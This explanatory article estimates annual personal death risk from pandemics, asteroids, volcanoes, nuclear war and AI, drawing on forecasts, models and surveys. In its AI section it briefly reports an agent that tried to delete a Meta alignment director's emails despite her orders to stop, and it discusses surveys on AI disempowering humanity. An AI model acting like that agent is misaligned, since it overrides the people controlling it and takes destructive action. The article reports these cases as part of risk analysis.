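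The paper describes its figures as a lower bound because they leave out bacteria, insect-borne diseases and pathogens unknown to science. Outsiders cannot easily update the estimates, since most of the code and some of the data are commercial secrets.

### Epidemics that people cause

Madhav and colleagues also left out laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. There are almost no large epidemics of this kind to count, so any line showing their risk over time has to rely on judgement. But the organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament kept engineered pathogens out of its main round because they worried about spreading information that could help someone cause harm. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, they asked about these pathogens in a separate survey instead.

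The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports on a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Respondents estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. Respondents then estimated how this probability would change if AI reached certain capabilities.

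| Situation in 2028 | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

AI had already met the condition in the second row. After the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it matched the virologists. The median respondent had expected this to happen only after 2030, according to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

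A later survey suggests that the current forecast is lower than 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (2026), Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the same year. The median forecast was again 0.3%, although the o3 result was already public. The two surveys had different participants, and the second also counted outbreaks that did at least $1 trillion of damage, which should, if anything, have raised the forecast. Perhaps the first group had overestimated how much they could learn about real attacks from the virology test.

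The second survey accompanied a randomised trial of whether AI helped novices with laboratory work. The median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the main tasks, but only 5% did, which was no better than the group without AI. When the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey learned this, their median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They forecast 0.7% if a repeat of the trial were to find that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

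Forecasts varied widely around these medians. In the first round of the later survey, a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed after respondents saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts.

These probabilities are not a person's risk of dying, because an epidemic can meet the threshold of 100,000 deaths by killing about 0.001% of humanity. If every such epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, a 0.3% annual probability would mean an average of 300 deaths a year. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a separate report that combines past cases with expert judgement, allows a better guess at the number of deaths. It estimates that if AI made it much easier for people with some scientific training to plan and carry out an attack, the annual probability of an epidemic started by a lone attacker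 might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the increase of 0.85 percentage points gives an average of 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

At an average of 1.4 million deaths per event, the first survey's 0.3% means about 4,200 expected deaths a year and its 1.5% means about 21,000. The higher figure is equivalent to a personal risk of about 0.0003% a year, less than a hundredth of the simulated risk from natural pandemics. But the average may be far too low for the worst cases, which cause most of the deaths in the simulations of natural pandemics. Forecasts with much higher thresholds would therefore be more useful for estimating personal risk than further forecasts with a threshold of 100,000 deaths.

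The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) could now supply such forecasts regularly. It publishes weekly probabilities from a group of AI models, including for biological risks, at several levels of severity. Whoever assembles the series will have to decide whether an epidemic that AI helped to cause belongs on the AI line or the pandemic line.

### Asteroids

An asteroid at least 1 km across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, and one at least 5 km across about once every 6 million years, according to estimates collected in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019). If the smaller asteroids killed 10% of humanity and the larger ones killed everyone, each person's risk of dying from an impact would be about 1 in 2.7 million a year.

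This base rate treats every century alike, but astronomers can calculate where a known asteroid will be decades from now. Each time a survey finds one and works out its orbit, a specific probability replaces that asteroid's part of the base rate, and for the next century the probability is nearly always close to zero. What remains is:

annual risk = base rate × share of asteroids not yet found + annual impact probabilities of known asteroids

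Suppose surveys had found 90% of all asteroids over 1 km across and none of those was going to hit Earth. This better information alone would lower the annual probability of such an impact from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 5 million.

The estimated probability that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth can change within days. Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and soon found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The published probability rose from 1.2% to 2.3% and then 2.6%, according to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Chance of asteroid hitting Earth is practically zero* (2025). On 18 February 2025 it reached 3.1%, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). It fell to 1.5% the next day, 0.28% the day after that, and 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000,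 by 24 February, when the International Asteroid Warning Network issued its final notice (IAWN (2025)).

The probability rose because the estimates were becoming more precise. Early observations allowed a wide range of orbits, so the asteroid could have been anywhere along a long strip of space on the day of the possible impact, and the Earth covered a small part of that strip. If all positions in the strip are equally likely, the chance of impact is the Earth's width divided by the strip's length. A strip 83 Earths long gives 1.2%. If new observations shorten it to 32 Earths and the Earth is still inside, the probability rises to 3.1%. Once the strip is short enough to leave the Earth outside, the probability falls towards zero. The asteroid Apophis followed the same pattern after its discovery in 2004, reaching 2.7% before falling to zero, and Scientific American correctly expected 2024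 YR4 to do the same.

When the probability of impact stood at 3.1%, there was still a 96.9% chance that the asteroid would miss and that further observations would eventually bring the probability down to zero. A reader who saw only the first few numbers could easily have expected the probability to keep rising. The warning network issues notifications only above 1%, so the cases that get public attention are mostly ones in which the probability has already risen.

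2024 YR4 is a useful model for the other lines because the event and date stayed the same throughout, and each new probability came from new measurements that other groups could check. However, it would barely have affected a chart of global deaths, because it could have caused severe damage only to a local region. The asteroid was between 40 and 90 metres wide, according to the European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*.

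### Volcanic eruptions

Volcanologists estimate how often large eruptions happen by counting past ones, because they have nothing like an asteroid's orbit from which to predict the next. Their estimates vary widely, even for eruptions of the same size. For eruptions that eject at least 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list a 2004 estimate of once in 1.1 million years and a 2018 estimate of once in 17,000 years. Much larger outpourings of lava, called flood basalts, happen about once in 20–30 million years, and scientists have linked some of them to mass extinctions.

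The share killed is even less certain. The largest eruption of the past 2 million years, at Toba in Indonesia, took place about 74,000 years ago. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* lists a 97% drop in the human population, possibly caused by the eruption. Some researchers have argued that the population became very small at about that time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues review evidence against a disaster on that scale. Some climate records show no severe volcanic winter in Africa, people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most great ape species show no drop in numbers. A short catastrophe followed by a quick recovery could still be absent from the climate and archaeological records.

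The table shows how these disagreements affect the estimated annual personal risk. The 1% and 10% figures are examples, and 97% is the highest estimate for Toba.

| Share killed | One eruption in 17,000 years | One eruption in 1.1 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 110 million |
| 10% | 1 in 170,000 | 1 in 11 million |
| 97% | 1 in 17,500 | 1 in 1.1 million |

The highest and lowest results for volcanoes differ by a factor of about 6,000, while the range a commenter suggested for the AI line, a factor of ten each way, spans a factor of 100. The reader's expectation that existing dangers would have narrower estimates is therefore wrong for volcanoes, at least when the chart shows deaths. It is more accurate for natural pandemics, where the curve and the simulations give personal risks within a factor of about three of each other.

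### An upper bound on natural extinction

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use how long humans have survived to set an upper limit on the total risk of extinction from natural causes, which avoids having to estimate the risk from each hazard separately. If the annual extinction rate is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. An annual rate above 1 in 87,000 would have given them less than a 10% chance of surviving that long, and a rate above 1 in 14,000 would have given them less than a one in a million chance.

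The genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human species, has existed for about 2 million years. Using that period and the 10% standard, the paper concludes that the annual probability of natural extinction is likely below 1 in 870,000. This tighter bound assumes that modern humans are no more vulnerable than the genus as a whole, which survived even though several of its species died out.

This calculation could understate the risk, because people can only do it if their ancestors survived, however dangerous the past was. The authors tested several models of how long a species needs before it can study its own history. In the simplest one, where that ability could arise at any time, the bound for 200,000 years loosens by a factor of less than two. If natural extinction had been very likely, the few species that survived to do the calculation would mostly have developed science early and so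 have a short history. The bound fails only if developing science almost always takes close to 200,000 years, which the authors consider implausible.

The *Stern Review*'s 0.1% annual chance of extinction is 870 times the tighter bound, so if it were a prediction, nearly all of that risk would have to come from human-made dangers. The bound is also far below the 0.032% annual personal risk from simulated pandemics, so most of the natural risk to someone alive today comes from disasters that the great majority of people would survive, which the bound does not limit.

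Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, objects that natural events can now trigger harmful human reactions that were impossible in the distant past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite his example of a country that mistakes a minor asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliates. Modern travel can also spread a disease that would once have stayed in one region. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that their bound covers only risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. They reply that if the risk from a natural hazard were now more than twice the bound, most of that risk would have to come from modern conditions. The bound can therefore still serve as an estimate of natural risk, but the chart would also have to include deaths from a nuclear war triggered by an asteroid.

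## Nuclear war

The US used nuclear weapons against Japan in 1945, when no other country had them. No two nuclear-armed countries have ever fought a nuclear war, so, unlike for pandemics, there are no past cases to count. Estimates of the annual probability of such a war are based on how long the world has gone without one, on near misses and on asking people.

### Counting the years since 1945

Luisa Rodriguez's *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (Rethink Priorities, 2019) starts with a base rate of 1.4% a year, because one war in 74 years had involved nuclear weapons. The same calculation in 2026 gives 1.2%. Rodriguez puts little weight on this base rate because the US faced no threat of nuclear retaliation in 1945, while any country that attacked a nuclear power today would face one.

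Excluding 1945, there have been no nuclear wars. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, by the Stanford electrical engineer Martin Hellman, dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955. The method that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues applied to natural extinction also works for nuclear war. If the annual risk had been above 3.2%, the chance of getting through the 71 years since 1955 without a nuclear war would have been less than 10%.

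The record provides little evidence for distinguishing between annual risks below that limit. The chance of 71 peaceful years is 49% if the annual risk is 1% and 93% if it is 0.1%, so the peace would be unsurprising in either case. A series of yearly risk estimates based only on this count would also fall slowly with each peaceful year, even during a crisis.

### Near misses

Hellman gets more information from the same period by looking at partial failures, as engineers do. No Concorde had crashed before July 2000, but its tyres had failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. The crash that month began with a burst tyre and a ruptured tank, followed by a fire. An analyst could have estimated the risk of such a crash beforehand by multiplying the rate of tyre failures by the probability of each later step,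 using data from other aircraft for the steps no Concorde had yet reached.

The simplest version for nuclear war has two terms:

annual probability = major crises per year × probability that a crisis ends in nuclear war

Hellman counts one major crisis in the 66 years from 1955, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which gives a rate of about 1.5% a year. The probability that such a crisis leads to war is much harder to estimate, even for one that historians have studied closely. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, which would make the annual probability of war 0.5–0.8%. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk at one in 100, which would make the annual probability 0.015%.

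Neither man knew at the time that Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons, or that the Soviet submarines American destroyers were forcing to the surface carried nuclear torpedoes. According to a crew member, one submarine captain ordered his torpedo armed before another officer talked him out of it. Hellman thinks about 25% is a reasonable estimate of the probability that this incident alone could have led to the torpedo's use.

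His overall estimate is about 1% a year, with a range from a third of a percent to 3%. He rejects 10% a year because 66 years without a nuclear war would then have been extremely unlikely. He rejects 0.1% because the world could then expect to go about a thousand years before a nuclear war, long enough for fifteen crises like the Cuban missile crisis, and he doubts that all fifteen would end peacefully. This second argument depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. If each crisis carried Kennedy's one in three chance of nuclear war, at least one of the fifteen would almost certainly lead to it, but with Bundy's one in 100 the chance is only 14%.

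### False alarms

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled a single route to war, in which the US or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what its leaders believe is a counterattack. In the American system, operators investigate when one type of sensor gives a warning. If a second type confirms it, a higher-level conference meets. A high-confidence warning then goes to the president, who may have half an hour to decide, or almost no time if the missiles seem to come from a nearby submarine.

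The model multiplies the yearly number of alarms by the probability of each later step. Records from 1977 to 1983 cover the early steps. There were between 43 and 255 low-level alarms a year. Two alarms reached the second stage in each of three years, and none did in the other four.

No leader has ever launched missiles in response to a false alarm, so the last step needs a rule for events with no cases. The model starts by treating every launch probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n serious alarms without a launch, the average estimate for the next one is then:

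1 / (n + 2)

Ten alarms without a launch would give a probability of one in twelve. The rule gives high probabilities when there have been few alarms, simply because there is little evidence yet that leaders don't launch.

Barrett and colleagues' model gives a median annual probability of nuclear war of 0.9%, a mean of 2%, and a 90% interval of 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the median falls to 0.3% and the mean to 1%. Expected deaths should be calculated from the mean because it gives the worst possibilities their full weight. Barrett and colleagues warn that some inputs are probably too high and that the model omits many ways a war could start, so they trust the ranges more than any single value.

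The main disagreement is about whether near misses ended safely because of luck or because the checks on false alarms work well. In 1960 an American warning system reported a Russian missile launch with 99.9% certainty, but it had detected the rising moon. Rodriguez notes that many such incidents ended similarly, when staff checked other systems and found no sign of an attack. A longer list of false alarms is evidence of luck only if some of them came close to getting past these later checks.

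### Asking experts and forecasters

Rodriguez also collected surveys and converted their answers to annual probabilities.

| Who answered | Event | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Security experts, 2005 (Lugar survey) | A nuclear attack anywhere within 10 years | 2.2% |
| Conference participants in Oxford, 2008 | Nuclear wars kill at least 1 million people by 2100 | 0.39% |
| The same participants | Nuclear wars kill at least 1 billion people by 2100 | 0.12% |
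| 50 security experts, 2015 | A nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia within 20 years | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters, 2018 | A state's nuclear attack kills someone before 2021 | 0.40% |
| The same superforecasters | Such an attack kills someone in Russia | 0.01% |

The 2.2% estimate is the least suitable for a nuclear war line because 79% of the Lugar survey's respondents expected any attack to come from terrorists.

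Rodriguez combined her evidence and estimated the annual chance of any nuclear war at 1.1% and of one between the US and Russia at 0.38%. The commenter used the US–Russia figure from before a correction, 0.39%, to put nuclear war above AI on the 2022 chart. The corrected figure is the simple average of 0.9% from the false-alarm model, 0.24% from the 2015 poll and 0.01% from the superforecasters, so the model accounts for more than three-quarters of it. A geometric mean, which forecasters often prefer when estimates differ by factors of ten, would be 0.13%. Using that mean lowers the commenter's thirty-year risk from nuclear war from 5.7% to 1.9%, below the chart's 3.7% for AI.

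The largest survey of nuclear experts came later, from the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, which works on reducing nuclear risk. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger et al., 2024) reports how likely 110 experts and 41 superforecasters thought it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The experts had worked in nuclear policy or a related field for at least five years, or at least two years with a relevant graduate degree.

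The median expert gave a probability of 5%, the median superforecaster 1%, and a sample of the American public 10%. The answers date from spring 2024 and cover about 20 years, so they come to about 0.25%, 0.05% and 0.5% a year. Respondents considered a war between Russia and NATO the most likely cause, but spread the risk fairly evenly between that and four other conflicts: China and the US, the Korean peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran.

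There is no strong reason to prefer the superforecasters' lower figure. Williams and colleagues point out that most of the evidence for superforecasters' accuracy comes from questions about the next one to six months, not the next twenty years. The expert sample also has a weakness, since it included very few people from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

The study also reports the 2015 poll inconsistently, which shows how easily survey results change when people copy them. Its text gives a 5% chance within 25 years of a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War, or about 0.2% a year. Its table gives a 6.8% chance of the same event by 2030, or about 0.45% a year.

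### Deaths from blast and famine

The study's threshold of 10 million deaths is about 0.12% of humanity, and a nuclear war could kill far more. Smoke from burning cities could rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight for years and cause crops to fail. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that over 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between the US and Russia. These are at least 25% and 63% of a world population of 8 billion. ÓhÉigeartaigh compares this with work by Reisner and colleagues, who predict that fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely, so the consequences would be less severe.

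Less soot would reduce famine but not deaths from blast, fire and radiation. To see how much the death toll depends on famine, suppose a US–Russia war killed 80 million people directly, or 1% of humanity, and no famine followed. This scenario is an assumption, not a result from Reisner and colleagues, though Rethink Priorities also refers to tens of millions of lives at risk in the two countries.

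The risk differs by country. About 485 million people live in the US and Russia. Even if all of them died, a death toll of 5 billion would include 4.5 billion people elsewhere, or 60% of everyone outside the two countries. The table uses the 0.38% annual probability of war and assumes that all the direct deaths happen in the US and Russia.

| Where a person lives | Annual risk with famine | Annual risk without famine |
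|---|---|---|
| World average | 0.24% | 0.004% |
| US or Russia | up to 0.38% | 0.06% |
| Elsewhere | at least 0.23% | close to zero |

For an American, including the famine raises the risk by at most about six times. For a Brazilian, the famine accounts for almost all of the risk, although food-exporting countries would probably suffer less than average. Whether nuclear war ranks above natural pandemics worldwide also depends on the soot estimates. The personal risk from nuclear war is about seven times the 0.032% a year from simulated natural pandemics if famine is included, and about an eighth of the pandemic risk if it is not.

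The share of people a nuclear war would kill can also change over time. Countries had more than 70,000 warheads at the peak in the 1980s and now have about 12,500, so a series going back to the Cold War could not use the same share for every year.

### A line for the United Kingdom

The man in the 2022 chart lived in the UK, so a line for the UK can be compared with his other risks. The table covers a war between Russia and NATO. Its low probability is a fifth of the superforecasters' annual figure from 2024, and its middle probability is a fifth of the experts', because respondents spread the risk fairly evenly over five conflicts. The high probability is Hellman's 1%.

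| | Annual probability of war | Share of Britons killed | Personal risk per year | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.01% | 10% | 0.001% | 0.03% |
| Middle | 0.05% | 50% | 0.025% | 0.7% |
| High | 1% | 90% | 0.9% | 24% |

The shares of people killed are assumptions. The 10% represents a war with few British targets and no famine, the 50% is the commenter's figure, and the 90% represents a heavy attack followed by famine.

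The middle line is well below the chart's 3.7% for AI and 5.3% for ordinary causes, while the high line is far above both. Most of the 900-fold range comes from the probability of war, which varies by a factor of 100, while the share killed varies by a factor of nine. Better soot models would therefore narrow the British range less than the Brazilian one.

The table leaves out wars elsewhere. If Xia and colleagues are right that an India–Pakistan war would kill 2 billion people, at least 300 million of the deaths would be outside those two countries, which have a combined population of about 1.7 billion. That is about 5% of everyone else. If such a war has a 0.05% chance of happening each year, it adds 0.0025% a year to the risk for a Briton with average exposure to the famine, which is a tenth of the middle figure.

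### How forecasts move in a crisis

A constant annual probability hides large changes in risk. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban Missile Crisis probably contained more than 10% of the total risk over the 66 years he considered. Showing such changes requires forecasts made during crises, and forecasters made many during the war in Ukraine.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the forecasting platform Metaculus recruited a team of its most accurate forecasters. They estimated a 0.35% chance that a full-scale nuclear war would begin that year, according to Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*. A war counted as full-scale if the US and Russia each launched at least 100 warheads at the other or its allies. The forecasters considered this probability similar to the annual risk during the Cold War.

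Other estimates are much higher. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) compared the risk before Russia invaded Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With one bullet in six chambers, these correspond to 1.1% and 17% a year. The post *Why I think there's a one in six chance of an imminent global nuclear war* also arrived at 17%, by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. It gave an 80% chance that NATO would respond to Russian use of a nuclear weapon in Ukraine with a conventional strike on Russian forces, and a 70% chance that rapid escalation would follow. The total implies about a 30% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine.

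The absence of nuclear war afterward is weak evidence of who was right, because even a 17% annual risk leaves an 83% chance of no nuclear war in a given year.

Forecasters disagreed even more about individual risk. In March 2022, eight people with excellent records estimated the chance that a Russian nuclear weapon would kill someone in London within the next month. According to Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), their estimates ranged from 0.02% to 0.000000005%, a factor of 4 million. *Ukraine Post 8* lists the steps in such forecasts: NATO and Russia fight, the fighting turns nuclear, a weapon hits London, the person has not left, and the person dies. Two people who differ by a factor of about 20 on each of five steps will differ by a factor of more than 3 million on the result.

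An estimate can also rise because its author changed the method. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) reports Hellman's earlier figure, a chance of at least 10% that nuclear war would cut short a person's life, or about 0.12% a year over 85 years. His later estimate for war itself was 1% a year. This does not mean that the danger grew eightfold, because he had chosen cautious inputs for the earlier figure to avoid sounding alarmist and later stopped doing so.

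Participants in the 2024 expert survey estimated in advance how particular events would change their forecasts, which makes updating more orderly. The median participant thought that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The median expert thought that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double the risk and that an Iranian nuclear weapon would raise it by half. If China invaded Taiwan, the experts' annual 0.25% would therefore become about 0.5% until a new survey replaced it. But the survey's list of events omitted some important ones, such as the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale air combat, missile and drone strikes between nuclear-armed states.

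### Forecasts from 2026

The newest forecasts are frequent but hard to use for estimating the risk of death. The crowd forecast for Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2027, will a nuclear device be detonated* is about 29%, but the question includes nuclear tests, which would kill few people or none.

*Nuclear weapon used offensively in 2026*, a small play-money prediction market on Manifold, comes closer to the right event. Its probability has been both 5% and 2%. The 2% figure must be the later one, because more play money had been traded by then. Some of the fall may be only because less of the year was left. Even 2% is several times higher than most of the estimates above, but the market would count the use of a single weapon that killed very few people.

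The UN's 2026 Global Risk Report asked about 1,300 people from governments, business and other fields when they expected various dangers to take effect. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026), 36% expected to see the effects of a large-scale war within a year. This is a share of respondents, not a 36% probability, and the war need not be nuclear. Large-scale war had climbed 16 places since 2024 in the ranking of how soon respondents expected each danger.

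In October 2026, a commission of 37 experts convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* placed nuclear war and malicious use of AI at the top of 17 threats to health, as Benton (2026) reports in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*. The commission plans to update the assessment every year. It compares threats by how many more healthy years of life people would lose between 2025 and 2100 in a plausible worst scenario than in a plausible best one, according to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*. Converting that difference into an annual risk of death would require a probability for each scenario.

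### The Doomsday Clock

Since 1947, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published a clock on which midnight stands for global catastrophe, and its experts move the hands to show how close they think the world is. The clock is the longest regular series on nuclear danger, but it does not give probabilities. It stood at 17 minutes to midnight in 1991 and at 85 seconds in the *Bulletin*'s November 2026 issue.

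The Doomsday Clock does not define how much risk a minute represents, so its settings are equally consistent with very different changes in risk. If risk doubles whenever the time left to midnight halves, it is now twelve times as high as in 1991. If risk is instead proportional to how far the minute hand has moved round the hour, it is only 1.4 times as high.

The clock's setting also changes too rarely to follow a crisis. It stayed at seven minutes to midnight through the Cuban missile crisis, and moved back to twelve minutes in 1963. Since 2007 the *Bulletin* has also taken climate change into account, so a recent move may have little to do with nuclear weapons. A chart of annual risk could show the changes as dated notes along the time axis, with the *Bulletin*'s reasons for each one, but the settings can't be used as values for the nuclear line.

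## Deaths from AI, counted and forecast

People already die every year in events that involve AI, such as crashes of partly automated cars. Someone drawing the AI line could count these deaths and then add forecasts of a catastrophe. But the deaths are harder to count than they might seem, and the count is of little use in forecasting a catastrophe.

### Deaths on record

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of media reports about harm from AI. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 events added to it between May and July 2026, ending with incident 1618. More than half concern scams, political manipulation, sexual images or errors in legal and other formal documents. At least seven involve deaths: two suicides, a mass shooting at Florida State University, killings in Florida and Maine, a car crash at a Texas home, and an American strike on an Iranian primary school.

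The database lists incidents in which AI "reportedly" or "allegedly" played a part, as the titles put it, without establishing that AI caused a death. In the Florida killings, someone reportedly asked ChatGPT about hiding bodies, which would not make ChatGPT the cause of the deaths. Another entry covers Google's earthquake alert system, which reportedly underestimated the 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The earthquake killed more than 50,000 people. Some of them might have survived with a warning, but nobody knows how many, so this entry could add anywhere from zero to thousands of deaths to a count.

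The number of events is rising, from fewer than 100 a year until 2022 to 362 in 2025, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by the website Globaia. Editors' methods can account for part of any such rise. Atherton explains that the latest batch contains a cluster from Kosovo because he searched older local news there. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) points out that totals for past years also change as editors add old events.

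The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which gathers news articles automatically. It held about 18,857 events in early November 2026, up from 14,652 in early May. AI software labels each event and writes a short reason. An "incident" is supposed to be an event in which AI directly or indirectly caused harm, and a "hazard" one in which it plausibly could. But the software labelled a near miss in Singapore an incident, although the autonomous vehicle never touched the schoolgirl crossing the road. The hazards include the possible use of AI to make unauthorised copies of a video game. The total therefore counts news events, and nobody can convert it into deaths.

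A single disputed case can also dominate a count of deaths. In May, a machine-written summary on the OECD monitor attributed more than 160 civilian deaths in Iran to an AI target-recognition error. The AI Incident Database more cautiously describes what is probably the same event, the strike on the school, as one in which a "purportedly" AI-enabled targeting system was "reportedly" implicated. Including this strike would probably add more to the year's total than all the chatbot and car cases in the batch combined.

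Official crash data use a clearer test. Since 2021, the US road-safety agency NHTSA has required companies to report serious crashes in which an automated driving system or an advanced driver-assistance system was running within the 30 seconds before impact. The reports show that the system was in use, but not that it caused the crash. For example, a crash counts even if a speeding driver hits a self-driving car and kills someone inside it. The reported deaths are a very small share of all US road deaths.

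Death certificates cannot provide a count of deaths from AI, because the International Classification of Diseases, which statisticians use to code causes of death, has no category for AI. A doctor or coroner may mention AI when describing how an injury happened, but the code does not record it. The classification sorts deaths from injury mainly by type of event and intent, so a death in a self-driving car is coded as a transport accident, and a suicide after conversations with a chatbot as intentional self-harm. Ordinary mortality statistics, including the life table behind the 2022 chart, already include these deaths, so a separate line for them would count them twice.

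Governments could count deaths from AI more accurately if they adopted the OECD's common reporting format. It has 29 criteria, and the mandatory ones include the severity of the harm and the connection between the AI system and the event. With this information, statisticians could at least separate deaths that AI caused from deaths in which it was involved but not the cause.

### Why the count says little about a catastrophe

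Even a generous count of deaths from AI would be far below the forecasts. If 1,000 people a year died worldwide in events involving AI, the personal risk would be about 1 in 8 million a year. The 2022 chart's 3.7% over thirty years is about 0.13% a year, or roughly 10 million expected deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. If the chart is right, almost all expected AI deaths would come from an event that has not happened yet.

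The counted deaths barely help to predict that event, because no common process produces both. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal user and an AI system that seizes control of a country's infrastructure would fail in different ways, so a fall in deaths of the first kind would be almost no evidence that the second had become less likely. Small epidemics, by contrast, help to predict large ones because both spread by contagion, which is why Marani and colleagues could fit one curve to all of them.

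Some events in which nobody died are more relevant. One entry in the AI Incident Database describes an AI agent that reportedly tried to delete the emails of a director of AI alignment at Meta despite her commands to stop. This resembles the partial failures that Hellman used to estimate the risk of nuclear war. But his method also needs a probability for each step between the partial failure and the disaster, and for AI most of those steps have never happened, so people have to estimate their probabilities by judgement.

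### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results and compares them with earlier ones.

In one question, unchanged since 2016, respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Since 2022 the survey has also included a question about the probability that AI causes human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Different respondents see different versions of this question.

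| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents to the whole survey | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Extremely bad outcome, if the machines exist | median 5% | median 5%, mean 14% | median 5%, mean 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI, at any time | – | median 5%, mean 15.7% | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| The same, because humans cannot control AI | – | median 10%, mean 20.5% | median 10%, mean 19.4% |
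| Extinction or disempowerment from AI within 100 years | – | – | median 5%, mean 14.4% |

The median probability given for an extremely bad outcome has been 5% in every published round. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% while many individual answers change. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell by about a third.

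A chart of that mean would show AI becoming less dangerous in just over a year. But the mean for extinction or disempowerment at any time barely moved over the same period. Its 2022 value comes from only 149 people and has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, which is too imprecise to detect a small change in either direction. The pool of invited authors also changed, from two machine-learning conferences in the first two rounds to six conferences and journals in the third.

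Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of existing moved from 2060 to 2047. Answers to the first question don't reflect this change, because the question assumes that such machines will exist. A person's risk over the next thirty years could therefore rise while the survey's most consistent series falls.

Answers to the versions of the second question are also inconsistent. Extinction because humans cannot control AI is one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet its median and mean estimates were higher in both rounds. In 2023 the means differed by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a specific mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

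Only the version with a 100-year limit converts into an annual risk. Spread evenly over the century, its median is 0.05% a year and its mean is 0.16%. The mean is higher because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. Neither figure is a risk of death because, as with Carlsmith's estimate, people can lose power permanently and stay alive. AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges that respondents may have put only a small part of their probability on literal extinction, since several wrote in other outcomes.

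### Who answers

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. Critics suspect that those who worry about AI were more likely to respond. AI Impacts gives several reasons to think that such a bias did not produce the 5% median. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, and about 95% of people who answered any question finished the survey. Most importantly, respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

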